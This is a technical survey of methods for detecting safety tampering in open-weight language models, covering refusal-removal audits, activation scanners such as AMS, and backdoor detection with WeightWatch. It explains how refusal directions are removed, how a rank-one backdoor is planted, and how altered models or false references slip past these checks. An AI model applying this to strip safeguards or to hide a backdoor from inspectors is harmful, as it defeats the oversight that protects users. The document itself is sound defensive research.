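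Each layer's score is the largest of three numbers. The first is the concentration of the change multiplied by its opposition to the base weights. The second is that product multiplied by the agreement between the two kinds of matrix. The third is the fall in the smallest singular value. Agreement can't exceed 1, so the second number is usually smaller than the first. Opposition to the base weights therefore probably affects the score more than the coupling between matrices, for which the audit is named.

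The model's score is the median of the scores for five layers in the middle half of the model. This keeps one odd layer from causing a false alarm, but it hides a change confined to one or two of the five, so an inspector should also check each layer's score.

### A test on 44 public models

Huang and colleagues applied the audit and three simpler tests to 44 models from the Hub. People had removed refusals from 23 of them, and the other 21 were benign fine-tunes and similar derivatives.

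| Test | AUROC | Tampered models caught without a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weight difference | 0.57 | 1 of 23 |
| Concentration in single matrices (E1) | 0.94 | 17 of 23 |
| Smallest singular value | 0.47 | 0 of 23 |
| Coupling audit | 1.00 | 23 of 23 |

The size test divides the norm of the weight difference (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) by the norm of the base weights. Abliteration is a small change by this measure. If a matrix has 4,096 equally strong output directions, removing one reduces its squared norm by 1/4,096, so the norm of the difference is 1/64 of the original, or about 1.6%. Fourteen of the 23 tampered models had changed by 1.8% to 3.1%. Harmless training often changes the weights far more, and a coding version of Qwen differed from its reference by 127%. Two unrelated matrices of equal norm would differ by about 141%, so this model was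 probably easy for the coupling audit to clear.

The test of the smallest singular value did worse than chance because many unmodified matrices already have singular values close to zero. It gave its maximum score to 17 of the 21 benign models. It can also miss a partial removal. In the toy example, removing half of the top row lowers the smallest singular value only from 0.37 to 0.30. Huang and colleagues attribute this test to Hurtado, but Hurtado's paper doesn't contain it.

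E1 did much better. Six of the tampered models scored between 0.01 and 0.39, below one benign model that scored 0.43. Huang and colleagues attribute these misses to rescaled rows, edits to only one kind of matrix and other variations in the editing method. E1 caught no tampered layers in their laboratory test, but the harmless comparisons there included rank-one adapters, which always score exactly 1. Adapters usually have a higher rank, such as 8 or 16, so E1 would probably do better in practice than it did in that test.

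Huang and colleagues adapted their single-matrix test from *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026). The detector in that paper combines five statistics from each of four matrices to find backdoored adapters. Its accuracy on backdoors doesn't show how well Huang and colleagues' test works, because they used only a version of one statistic and applied it to refusal removal.

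The coupling audit separated the two groups completely. The highest score for a benign model was 0.0292, and the lowest for a tampered one was 0.0915. That tampered model was a version of Phi-3.5 mini whose editor had made higher-rank changes that didn't match between the two kinds of matrix. The other 22 tampered models scored at least 0.88. A threshold of 0.5 would have missed the Phi-3.5 mini version. Perfect accuracy requires a threshold between 0.0292 and 0.0915, and someone who hadn't seen these scores might have chosen one outside that range.

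The sample is also small. If the false positive rate is p, the chance of no false alarms among 21 benign models is (1 − p)^21. This is 5% when p is about 0.13, so the result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 13% at 95% confidence. At that rate, screening 10,000 clean models would produce about 1,300 false alarms. The same calculation for the 23 tampered models gives an upper limit of about 12% on the miss rate.

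Both limits depend on the tested models resembling those an inspector will meet. Two uploaders made at least 11 of the 23 tampered models, so the sample contains fewer than 23 independent editing methods. Almost all of the tampered models had "abliterated" in their names, and their makers had little reason to hide the edit. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues added unrelated changes to conceal the removal. The audit detected every edited model when the added changes were twice as large as the edit, but it began to fail when they were three or four times as large.

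### When someone strengthens refusals

A concentrated change can also make a model refuse more. Hurtado took an abliterated model that refused 12% of harmful requests and retrained it until it refused all of them, and E1 was still 1.0. But if Hurtado compared the retrained model with the original, the earlier abliteration could account for much of that score, so this experiment doesn't establish what strengthening refusals does by itself.

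*Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) describes a clearer case, in which the edit adds a rank-one change to every matrix that feeds the residual stream. The change uses the same column of numbers for every matrix, but the row depends on the matrix. E1 must therefore be 1 for each edited matrix. The edit raised the share of harmful requests that Yi-6B-Chat refused from 81.3% to 99.5% and lowered the share of harmless requests it answered from 99.6% to 97.7%.

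Someone might make such an edit to repair a specialised model. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes adding a base model's refusal direction to one layer of a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on medical data. The success rate of an automated attack then fell from 31% to 4%. An inspector who relied on E1 could mistake the repaired layer for a sign of abliteration.

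Hurtado tried to solve this problem by checking whether the change was along the refusal direction, but that didn't help because strengthening and removal both affect that direction. The coupling audit instead checks whether the change subtracts the weights that were already there. To strengthen refusals, Abu Shairah and colleagues add a multiple of the average of the matrix's rows. In the toy matrix, the average row is (2, 3), which points almost the same way as the top row, (3, 4). Adding it would give an alignment score of 0, whereas removal gives 1. In a large matrix, the average row will usually be close to perpendicular to the refusal row, so the score should still be low. This is a prediction from the formula, because none of the 21 benign models in Huang and colleagues' test had strengthened refusals.

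### Refusals removed by retraining

The coupling audit checks for an edit that subtracts a direction from the weights. Someone can also remove refusals by training the model on examples of compliance, which does not necessarily leave the pattern that such an edit would. The audit examines only output matrices, so it will find no difference if the training changes only the matrices that attention uses to select and read information from earlier tokens.

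*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called TRACE for this case. The inspector trains several copies of the base model to comply with harmful requests, and others to refuse them or to perform ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding. The inspector then averages the weight differences of the harmful copies and, separately, those of the harmless copies, counting refusal training and ordinary tasks equally in the harmless average.

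The program then finds the mixture of the two averages that best matches the candidate's weight difference. If the best mixture is 0.6 times the harmful average plus 0.2 times the harmless one, the score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. The score rises with the share of the training data that was harmful, but it isn't an estimate of that share. Across 760 models built on four base models, the rank correlation between the score and the harmful share was at least 0.986.

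A model might get a high score just because its training data contained harmful prompts. To rule this out, Bao and colleagues trained pairs of models on identical prompts, teaching one to comply with the harmful ones and the other to refuse. TRACE distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.74 for the size of the weight difference and 0.68 for statistics based on singular values. TRACE also worked on harmful data that the reference copies had not been trained on. Four to eight reference copies of each kind were enough to distinguish a model whose training data was 10% harmful from one with no harmful data, with an AUROC of at least 0.97.

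These were mostly small fine-tunes, typically on 100 examples, and the researchers knew exactly how each had been made. A public model may have gone through several rounds of training on many thousands of examples. For every base model, an inspector also has to make new reference copies, including some made to comply with harmful requests. TRACE therefore takes more work than the coupling audit, which requires only the base and candidate models.

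### Choosing the wrong base

All these tests subtract a reference model's weights from the candidate's, so their results depend on the reference. Choosing the wrong reference by mistake may not invalidate the result. When Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 model with the pretrained release instead of the instruction-tuned one, E1 fell from 1.0 to 0.77. Instruction training had added other changes, but the removal of refusals still dominated the difference.

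The removal of refusals can be hard to detect if the reference model also differs from the inspected model by a much larger change. In Huang and colleagues' data, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B differs from Llama by 43.68%, while an abliterated copy of it differs from DeepSeek's release by only 1.91%. If an inspector compared the abliterated copy with Llama, the removal would make up about (1.91/43.68)², or 0.2%, of the total squared change, and both E1 and the coupling audit would probably miss it. The inspector should use DeepSeek's official release as the reference instead.

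A dishonest uploader can name an abliterated model as the base. In the toy example, the candidate and the false base would both be [[0, 0], [1, 2]], so their difference would be zero and there would be nothing to test. The reference therefore has to be an official release.

The coupling audit can't run without a base. It also fails if someone has pruned the candidate so that its matrices no longer match the base's. If someone has only reordered the blocks in a mixture-of-experts model, an inspector can undo that before running the audit. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) presents a way to distinguish edited from unedited weights without the original, but it concerns edits that replace individual facts. Huang and colleagues leave to future work a version of their audit that needs no reference model.

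### Which direction was removed

Even with the right base, a high score on the coupling audit means only that someone probably removed a direction. It may not have been the refusal direction, because the audit doesn't test what the direction does. Hurtado removed a direction perpendicular to the refusal direction from one model, and E1 was 1.0, but a guard model classified none of the replies as unsafe. Removing the refusal direction itself made 75% of the replies unsafe. The coupling audit would probably flag both edits, since each subtracts existing weights along one direction.

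People also have legitimate reasons to remove a direction. Abu Shairah and colleagues cite earlier work that did so to stop a model from refusing harmless requests. An uploader who had made such an edit could truthfully say that the model still refuses dangerous requests.

The effect of an edit also depends on how people use the model. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama 2 7B and tested it on 159 harmful requests. With the same edited weights, the model complied with 79.9% of the requests without its usual system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), but only 22.6% with the prompt.

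An inspector who gets a high score can extract the removed direction from the weight difference and compare it with the base model's refusal direction. If the two directions match, refusal removal is a much more likely explanation than an unrelated edit. To find the refusal direction, the inspector has to run the base model on harmful and harmless prompts and record its activations.

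## What do internal activations add, and how accurate are combined checks?

An inspector can find the base model's refusal direction by running harmful and harmless prompts through it, then run the same prompts through the candidate. If the candidate's activations don't separate the two kinds of prompt, either somebody has removed its refusals or nobody ever trained it to refuse. This helps distinguish refusal removal from an edit to an unrelated direction, which should barely affect the model's activations on harmful prompts. Activation tests are not very accurate by themselves. Adding a measure of the weight change makes them considerably more accurate, but most flags will still be false if tampering is rare.

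### Measuring the separation

The prompts come in matched pairs that differ mainly in harmfulness. For example, Google's scanner, AMS (Activation-based Model Scanner), pairs a question about building an explosive device at home with the same question about a birdhouse. The program feeds each prompt to the model, records the residual stream at the last token in one of the middle layers, and stops before the model writes anything. Google's announcement describes this as scanning "without sending a single prompt", which is misleading because a standard scan uses 96 prompts.

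The program uses the same method as an abliterator to find the direction that separates the two groups, then calculates how far each prompt's activations lie along it. The separation is the distance between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group, given in standard deviations (σ, which here does not refer to singular values).

In the toy model, the refusal direction was the first coordinate. Suppose three harmful prompts have first coordinates of 8, 9 and 10, and three harmless ones have 1, 2 and 3. The averages are 9 and 2, and each group has a standard deviation of 1, so the separation is 7σ. If an edit lowers the harmful prompts' coordinates to 2, 3 and 4, the separation falls to 1σ and the groups overlap.

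### Google's scanner

Google released AMS in April 2026. It measures the separation for three kinds of contrast, which cover harmful content, attempts to override the model's instructions, and requests a model should refuse. It uses 16 pairs of prompts for each. For each contrast it tries layers between 40% and 80% of the way through the model and keeps the one with the largest separation. A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

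AMS has two modes. The standalone scan (Tier 1) needs no reference. It passes a model if all three separations are above 3.5σ, issues a warning if the lowest is between 2σ and 3.5σ, and reports a critical result below that. The baseline comparison (Tier 2) checks the candidate against measurements from a trusted copy of the model it is supposed to be. The two models' directions must have a cosine similarity above 0.8, and their separations must differ by less than 20%. An inspector can keep just the measurements, which take up about 50 kilobytes, instead of the trusted copy.

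Google reported separations of 3.8σ to 8.4σ for instruction-tuned models, 3.3σ for abliterated ones, 1.1σ to 1.3σ for uncensored fine-tunes, and 0.69σ for a base model with no safety training. Compressing a model to 8 or 4 bits changed its separation by less than 5%. This makes the test useful for compressed copies, which fail a hash check even when no one has tampered with them.

The full results are less clear-cut. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026), a paper by the tool's developer at Google Cloud, reports them for 14 models. The table lists eight of these, with each model's separation for harmful content and the share of 20 harmful requests it answered.

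| Model | Kind | Separation | 95% interval | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Official chat model | 5.67σ | 4.03–10.30 | 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Official chat model | 4.66σ | 2.91–7.21 | 5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | Official chat model | 1.39σ | 0.95–2.74 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | Refusals removed | 3.33σ | 1.82–5.27 | 93% |
| Gemma 2 9B, abliterated | Refusals removed | 4.54σ | 2.53–6.61 | 100% |
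| DarkIdol (from Llama 3.1 8B) | Uncensored fine-tune | 5.45σ | 2.36–6.08 | 97% |
| Dolphin 2.9 (from Llama 3 8B) | Uncensored fine-tune | 1.32σ | 1.22–4.08 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base model | 0.69σ | 0.76–2.70 | 75% |

The announcement's figure of 3.3σ for abliterated models applies only to the Llama model. The abliterated Gemma passed with 4.54σ, close to the original's score. DarkIdol also passed, scoring higher than most of the official chat models.

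The intervals are wide because each score depends on just 16 pairs of prompts. Messenger calculated them by repeatedly drawing 16 pairs at random from the original 16, with repeats allowed, and measuring the separation again. Of the 42 intervals (three for each model), 26 contained the pass mark of 3.5σ. The scores also tend to be too high, because the program uses the same prompts to choose the direction and measure the separation. Three of the 14 scores for harmful content lie outside their intervals, with one official chat model's score above and both base models' scores below. Messenger recommends using the lower end of the interval, but then only two of the seven official chat models would pass on harmful content.

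Messenger chose the thresholds after seeing these 14 models. To test them more fairly, Messenger left out one model at a time, set the thresholds from the other 13, and classified the missing one. This method classified ten of the 14 correctly, or 71%. One of the four errors was the official Mistral model, which the scan rated as critical. Messenger considers that rating correct because the model answered 95% of the harmful requests. It is correct about safety, but it would be a false alarm for tampering, because Mistral itself released the model in that state. According to the *AMS* documentation, the scan may also flag base models, even though nobody intended them to refuse anything.

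Across the 14 models, those with a larger separation tended to give fewer harmful answers. The correlation was −0.55, so separation accounts for about 30% of the variation in how often the models complied. A correlation based only on the models' rank order was weaker and could be due to chance.

### How two altered models passed

The standalone scan finds whichever direction best separates the prompts in the candidate, whether or not the original model used that direction to refuse. Suppose an edit to the toy model changes the average for harmful prompts from (9, 4) to (2, 11) and leaves the harmless average at (2, 4). The averages no longer differ along the refusal direction, which is the first coordinate, but they now differ by the same distance of 7 along the second. If the spread is the same, the scan will again report 7σ.

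The effect on Gemma was milder. Gemma 2 normalizes each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. The uploader says this made the usual edit less effective, so they used a different procedure. That procedure rotated the direction that separates the two groups of prompts but didn't bring the groups much closer together. Scanning other layers doesn't help, because the separation is nearly the same in the altered and original models at every layer.

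Messenger reports that the baseline comparison catches the altered Gemma, but this is doubtful. At the layer where the original's separation was clearest, the two models' directions had a similarity of 0.83 and their separations differed by about 15%, both within AMS's limits. The similarity fell as low as 0.70 in other layers, so the result depends on which layer AMS uses. AMS's documentation also gives a looser limit of 0.7, under which the altered Gemma would pass at nearly every layer.

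A stricter limit would flag many harmless models. In Xu and Sheng's comparison of refusal directions, all seven merges and two of the seven ordinary fine-tunes scored below 0.8 against their base models. They averaged the direction over many layers and used different prompts, so their scores may differ from AMS's. Still, the overlap in scores between harmless and harmful changes is a problem for any fixed limit.

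DarkIdol is even harder to detect, and neither mode of AMS detects it. Its separation stayed above 4σ in every layer Messenger examined, and its direction was almost the same as the original Llama's. Messenger suggests that the training may have changed mainly the last layers or the final step that converts activations into words, but did not verify this.

### Recognising harm and refusing

DarkIdol may still recognise harmful requests and answer them anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues recorded activations at two places in the prompt in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. At the last token of the user's request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, and harmful requests that the model went on to answer still clustered with the other harmful ones. At the end of the prompt, after the markers that the chat template adds, activations clustered by whether the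 model would refuse.

To check that harmfulness and refusal were different signals, the researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm. When they added the harmfulness direction to the activations for a harmless request, the model's answer changed from no to yes. Adding the refusal direction usually left the answer at no, even though it can make a model refuse. Retraining a model to comply with harmful requests had little effect on the harmfulness signal.

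Comparing harmful and harmless prompts can pick up either signal. Which one AMS measures may depend on whether it includes the template's closing markers. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a guard. Running on Qwen2, it recognised 75% of harmful requests written as persuasion, compared with 17.8% for the guard model Llama Guard 3. The signal survives retraining, which makes it effective in a guard but of little use for detecting retraining.

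### Adding the change in the weights

The audit that Hurtado published in July 2026 uses the reference's refusal direction for both models instead of finding a new one for the candidate. For each model, the program measures the distance between harmful and harmless prompts along that direction and averages it over roughly the middle third of the layers. This average is the model's gap, and the audit's activation score is a ratio:

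ρ = gap of the candidate / gap of the reference

An intact candidate has a ρ near 1, and abliteration moves it towards 0. In the first toy example, the gap fell from 7 to 1, so ρ is 1/7, about 0.14. In the second, where the separation moved to the other coordinate, ρ is 0, although the standalone scan would not detect the change. Dividing by the reference's gap also lets an inspector compare scores from models whose activations differ in scale. But ρ may not reveal a slight turn like Gemma's. If the distance between the groups stays the same and the direction turns to a similarity of 0.83, ρ falls only to 0.83.

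Hurtado used 500 pairs of prompts, far more than AMS does. The harmful prompts came from publicly available safety tests, and for each one Hurtado wrote a harmless prompt on a similar topic that began with the same verb. The experiment described in the previous section shows the benefit of ρ most clearly. In it, Hurtado removed either the refusal direction or one perpendicular to it. E1, which measures how concentrated a weight change is, couldn't distinguish the two edits. But ρ fell to about 0 after Hurtado removed the refusal direction and stayed at 0.99 after the perpendicular edit, which left the refusals intact.

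The audit combines ρ and E1 into one score. Since the two vary by different amounts, the program first standardizes them, which means subtracting the average for a group of models and dividing by the standard deviation. It reverses the sign of ρ, so that a high score is suspicious in both cases, and adds the results:

s = z(−ρ) + z(E1)

Suppose that ρ and E1 both average 0.6 in the group, with a standard deviation of 0.3. An abliterated model with a ρ of 0.15 and an E1 of 0.9 scores 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. An ordinary fine-tune with a ρ of 0.9 and an E1 of 0.3 scores −1 − 1 = −2. If an unusual method of removing refusals leaves ρ at 0.6 but E1 at 0.9, the model scores 0 + 1 = 1, still well above the fine-tune. The sum can therefore catch a model that looks suspicious on only one of the two measurements.

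### Hurtado's test on 94 models

Hurtado compiled a registry of 273 public checkpoints from the Qwen, DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Hurtado ran both the audit and a behavioural test on a single desktop computer, and had time to process only 71 models. Of these, 57 gave unsafe answers to harmful prompts, according to Qwen3Guard, and formed the tampered group. The other 14 still refused, so Hurtado left them out. A separate group of 37 harmless derivatives consisted of 26 fine-tunes, nine merges and two instruction-tuned models.

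On these 94 models, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for ρ alone and 0.90 for E1 alone. The improvement over E1 is probably real but may be very small, since its 95% interval runs from 0.005 to 0.09. At the threshold with the largest difference between the true and false positive rates, the audit caught 53 of the 57 tampered models and flagged five of the 37 harmless ones.

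Those figures somewhat overstate the accuracy, because Hurtado chose the threshold using the same models it was tested on. For a stricter test, Hurtado left out one family at a time, set the threshold using the other three, and applied it to the one left out. The table shows the results of this stricter test, except for the AUROC, which was calculated from all the models together.

| Test | AUROC | Tampered models caught | Clean models flagged |
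|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 0.95 | 90% | 11% |
| Activation ratio ρ | 0.84 | 83% | 27% |
| Weight concentration E1 | 0.90 | 72% | 11% |
| AMS, baseline comparison | 0.66 | 42% | 20% |
| AMS, standalone scan | Not given | 35% | 6% |

The combined score caught more tampered models than E1 with no more false alarms. Its 95% intervals are 81% to 96% for tampered models caught and 3% to 22% for clean models flagged. It might do worse on an unfamiliar model family, because even in the stricter test the families were not all independent. DeepSeek made its distilled models by training existing Qwen models further, so if the threshold is set partly on one of these families, the other is not a completely new family to test it on.

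AMS did much worse here than in Google's announcement, partly because Google's figures came from a handful of models, which Messenger also used to choose the thresholds. Hurtado's version of the baseline comparison seems to have compared only the sizes of the separations, whereas AMS also compares their directions, so the official tool might do better than 42%. That difference doesn't explain the standalone scan's poor results, although that scan raised the fewest false alarms.

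Qwen3Guard supplied the labels for the tampered models, so a behavioural test with the same guard and prompts would have caught all 57 by definition. Hurtado's results therefore don't show that the audit can find a tampered model that such a test would miss. The labels seem sound. Hurtado had a second guard, Granite Guardian, judge whether the replies of 59 models were harmful, and it agreed with the labels for 55 of the models. Three of the other four had answered the harmful requests without writing anything that Granite Guardian considered harmful.

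Leaving out the 14 models that still refused also made the task easier. Partly successful abliteration still changes a checkpoint, and inspectors will encounter some cases of it. The harmless group included no quantized copies, although these are common on the Hub.

### Merges, multiple directions and reasoning models

The audit flagged two of the nine merges and three of the 26 fine-tunes. Hurtado concludes that merges are the most likely to cause false alarms. This is plausible, but the evidence is only two flagged merges. A merge blends the refusal directions of its parents, so its activations may separate harmful prompts less clearly along any one parent's direction. Its weight change can also be large and concentrated.

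The harmless group contained no models whose owners had strengthened their refusals. E1 is also high for these models (see the previous section). Their ρ should be normal or high, which would lower the combined score, but Hurtado warns that the real false positive rate could be higher if such models are common.

The activation ratio, ρ, is less sensitive to edits made with tools such as Heretic, which can vary the edit from layer to layer. Refusal involves several directions, and ρ measures only one in each layer, so it captures only part of such an edit. E1 usually detects these models because it is computed separately for each matrix. If each matrix loses a single direction, E1 stays at 1 even when the direction differs between layers. Removing five equally strong directions from the same matrix would lower it to 0.2. The four tampered models that the combined audit missed were ordinary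 abliterations, and Hurtado doesn't explain why it missed them.

Reasoning models are a problem for any test that stops at the end of the prompt. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) found that whether these models refuse is often determined during the long chain of thought they write before answering. The researchers gave four models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts and generated five chains of thought per prompt and five answers per chain. Answers that followed the same chain agreed with each other much more than answers that shared only the prompt.

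For one prompt, which asked for help with identity theft, Yamaguchi and colleagues took different opening sentences from a DeepSeek model's chains of thought and had the model continue from each one 15 times. The model nearly always complied after an opening about "trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", but refused every time after one that began by observing that someone was asking how to do it. Because the prompt was the same, the activations at the end of it were too, so they could not have predicted which outcome would follow. The researchers chose this prompt because the chain of thought mattered so much. For many other prompts, the models refused however their chains of thought began.

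A model can also have a strong refusal signal for most of its reasoning and still comply. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to follow this signal through the whole chain of thought. In reasoning models that did badly on safety tests, the signal dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Safer models, including Phi and Qwen3's reasoning version, had little or no drop.

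E1 doesn't depend on where a model makes its decision, and Hurtado credits it with catching the altered reasoning models that ρ missed. To judge such models without the weights, an inspector would have to take measurements throughout the chain of thought, and nobody has tested an audit that does this. The labels for reasoning models are less certain than those for other models. Hurtado limited each reply to 256 tokens, which a reasoning model may use up before it begins its answer, and removed the chain of thought before the guard judged the reply.

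### What else activations can reveal

AMS and ρ test for only one kind of change, so a model can pass both and still be unsafe. For instance, someone could fine-tune a model to give reckless financial advice without affecting how it refuses requests for malware. An inspector can look for such a change by comparing the candidate's activations with the base model's on text unrelated to safety.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a simple way to learn what a model was fine-tuned on from its activations. The researchers ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through a base model and its fine-tune, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and averaged the differences across samples at each of the first five token positions. They then translated the average differences into words. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the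 words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". For a model that had developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers, they included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Adding a multiple of the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations also made it write text similar to its fine-tuning data.

The researchers tested this on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to work out each fine-tune's purpose. The agent did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

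This would be useful for a model like the medical fine-tune of Qwen in the first section, whose description would account for words about patients and symptoms but not words about hacking. But the 33 models were all trained on narrow sets of examples with a common theme. When the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data, most of the trace disappeared. Many public fine-tunes are trained on broad mixtures of data, so the absence of suspicious words shouldn't reassure an inspector.

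### How often a flag is right

Suppose a company uses Hurtado's combined score to screen 1,000 uploaded models, 20 of which have lost their refusals. If the score catches 90% of tampered models and flags 11% of clean ones, it will flag 18 of the 20 and about 108 of the other 980. Only 18 of the 126 flagged models, or one in seven, will have been tampered with. Two of the 874 unflagged models will also have been tampered with, so the chance that an unflagged model is tampered is about 0.2%, compared with 2% before screening.

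The one-in-seven figure depends heavily on the false positive rate, which Hurtado estimated from only 37 harmless models. If the rate were 3%, the lower end of the 95% interval, the audit would flag 29 clean uploads and more than a third of its flags would be correct. At 22%, the upper end, it would flag 216 clean uploads and one flag in 13 would be correct.

It also depends on how common tampering is. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on the Hub at the end of February 2026. The uncensored models that 10a Labs found, including compressed copies and merges, would be 0.46% of that total. Most of them were openly labelled, and nobody knows how many altered models have ordinary names, so the last row of the table is only an illustration.

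| Share of uploads tampered with | Tampered models caught per 1,000 uploads | Clean models flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% (as in Hurtado's test) | 546 | 43 | 93% |
| 2% | 18 | 108 | 14% |
| 0.46% | 4 | 109 | 4% |

Hurtado therefore recommends that a flag lead to a manual review, not an automatic rejection. The reviewer can start with a behavioural test, sending each flagged model 20 unsafe requests and comparing its replies with the base model's. This means sending 2,520 prompts to the 126 flagged models, instead of 20,000 to all 1,000 uploads. The test should clear most of the harmless models, but it would also clear a model that had lost its refusals only in a domain the requests don't cover.

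The time saved matters mainly to a company or hub that screens many models. According to Messenger's timings, scanning 1,000 models with AMS takes up to about 11 hours on one graphics processor, while testing them all with 20 harmful requests takes 33 to 50 hours. For someone choosing a single model, a behavioural test adds only two or three minutes, so there is no good reason to skip it. Messenger recommends a behavioural test even for models that pass AMS.

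### When the reference is wrong

The combined score is only as trustworthy as the reference, because ρ and E1 both compare the candidate with it. Accidentally using the wrong clean reference may do little harm. Doing so lowered E1 from 1.0 to 0.77 for the abliterated Qwen3 model from the previous section, but the audit still flagged the model.

The audit can miss tampering when the reference model has also been altered. Hurtado compared two abliterated models with references whose refusals had also been removed. Because both models in each comparison had undergone similar edits, the weight differences shrank and ρ rose to 0.69 and 0.73. The audit passed both candidates. If an uploader persuades the inspector to compare a model with itself, the weight difference is zero and ρ is 1, whatever the model does.

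Hurtado proposes accepting only a reference that the publisher has signed or one with trustworthy training records. Hurtado also suggests auditing the reference, but has not tested this. AMS's standalone scan needs no baseline, so it could serve as a first check. It gave a warning for the abliterated Llama, but it would have accepted the abliterated Gemma as a reference.

Even with a genuine reference, an owner who knows how the audit works can train a model to pass it and still comply with harmful requests. A low score is therefore better evidence against a careless merge than against deliberate concealment.

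## Can a backdoor be found by comparing a model with its clean base?

Comparing a model with its clean base can expose some backdoors, but finding a backdoor this way is harder than detecting abliteration (the removal of refusals). An inspector who suspects abliteration knows which behaviour to look for and can find the direction that drives it, whereas a backdoor's trigger and effect are both unknown. Every fine-tune changes the weights, so the inspector also has to work out what a change does and whether it fits the fine-tune's stated purpose.

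*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) uses abliterated models to illustrate the problem. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, and all of them have different weights from the original models. If someone had added a backdoor during abliteration, finding that the weights had changed would not reveal it.

### What a backdoor adds to the weights

A single rank-one component of the difference between a model's weights and those of its clean base can hold a whole backdoor, with the trigger as its input direction and the effect as its output direction.

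Suppose that ordinary prompts bring the toy model's stream to (3, 0) and a secret phrase brings it to (0, 2). An attacker adds a matrix with rows (0, 4) and (0, 0) to the layer's matrix. For an ordinary prompt, the addition contributes 0 × 3 + 4 × 0 = 0, so nothing changes. For the secret phrase, it contributes 0 × 0 + 4 × 2 = 8 to the first coordinate. An inspector who subtracts the base model's matrix gets a single piece of strength 4, and can see without knowing the phrase that the backdoor responds to the second coordinate and writes to the first.

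In a real model, these directions are lists of thousands of numbers with no labels, and harmless training adds many other pieces. There is some reason to expect a backdoor's piece to be among the strongest. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) shows that if a matrix receives the same input v at every training step, each step changes it by a column of numbers times the row vᵀ. These changes add up to another column times vᵀ, so the total change has rank one however long the training lasts. Real training examples vary, but a trigger that recurs in hundreds of them could have a similar effect.

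### Watching the strongest directions

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, subtracts the base model's attention output and feed-forward output matrices from the candidate's in each layer. It keeps the output directions of the 20 strongest components of each difference, giving 40 directions per layer. It then runs ordinary conversations through the candidate and records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. For example, if the similarity for one direction has always been between −0.1 and 0.3, and a new conversation reaches 0.8, WeightWatch flags that conversation.

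False alarms become rarer as the program processes more conversations. After n − 1 ordinary conversations, the next one has a 1/n chance of setting a new high for a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. WeightWatch skips the last three layers, so it monitors 40 directions in each of the other 29 layers of a 32-layer model, or 1,160 in total. After 45,000 conversations, this upper bound is about 5%. The measured rate was below 1%, perhaps because odd conversations tend to set records in many directions at once.

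The researchers tested WeightWatch on versions of Llama 2 7B that complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. The table shows how many conversations with the trigger WeightWatch had flagged by the end of the model's reply.

| How the model got its backdoor | Checkpoints | Triggered conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 4 | 100% for each |
| LoRA, any one of three words as the trigger | 1 | 67% |
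| Full fine-tuning, one word or a pair of words | 30 | 100% for each |
| Full fine-tuning, either of two words | 15 | 65% to 100%, average 93% |
| Poisoned feedback during safety training | 5 | 99% to 100% |

Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that the 67% result was low because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations. When they repeated the experiment with three unusual words, the share rose only to 70%, so common words can't fully explain the low result. The low scores for full fine-tuning came from checkpoints saved before the backdoor had fully formed. By the 300th training step, WeightWatch flagged every triggered conversation.

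The results also depend on the quality of the attacker's training data, which an inspector can't control. In an earlier version of the study, the fully fine-tuned models had learned from a smaller, less consistent dataset and often wrote incoherently. On average, WeightWatch flagged 56% of triggered conversations when the trigger was a pair of words and 73% when it was either of two words. After the researchers rebuilt the dataset and retrained the models, these averages rose to 100% and 93%.

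### A live alarm and a search before deployment

These figures are for WeightWatch used as a live monitor, where its input includes the trigger whenever the attacker uses it. Before deployment, the inspector has only ordinary text. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that an audit of this kind can't find a backdoor if none of the text contains the trigger. The inspector would have the suspicious direction but no conversation that activates it strongly enough to reveal its purpose.

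An audit can still show what else the fine-tuning emphasised. The researchers passed a million conversations through three official chat models and had GPT-5.1 summarise the ones that lay furthest along each direction. Qwen 2.5 had 26 directions whose summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one or two in the other models. It also used emoji in 25 of 50 replies where they would be appropriate, compared with 13 for OLMo and three for Llama. A topic's absence from the summaries is less informative. No summary for OLMo mentioned politics, although 1.7% to 3.7% of its fine-tuning examples were about politics.

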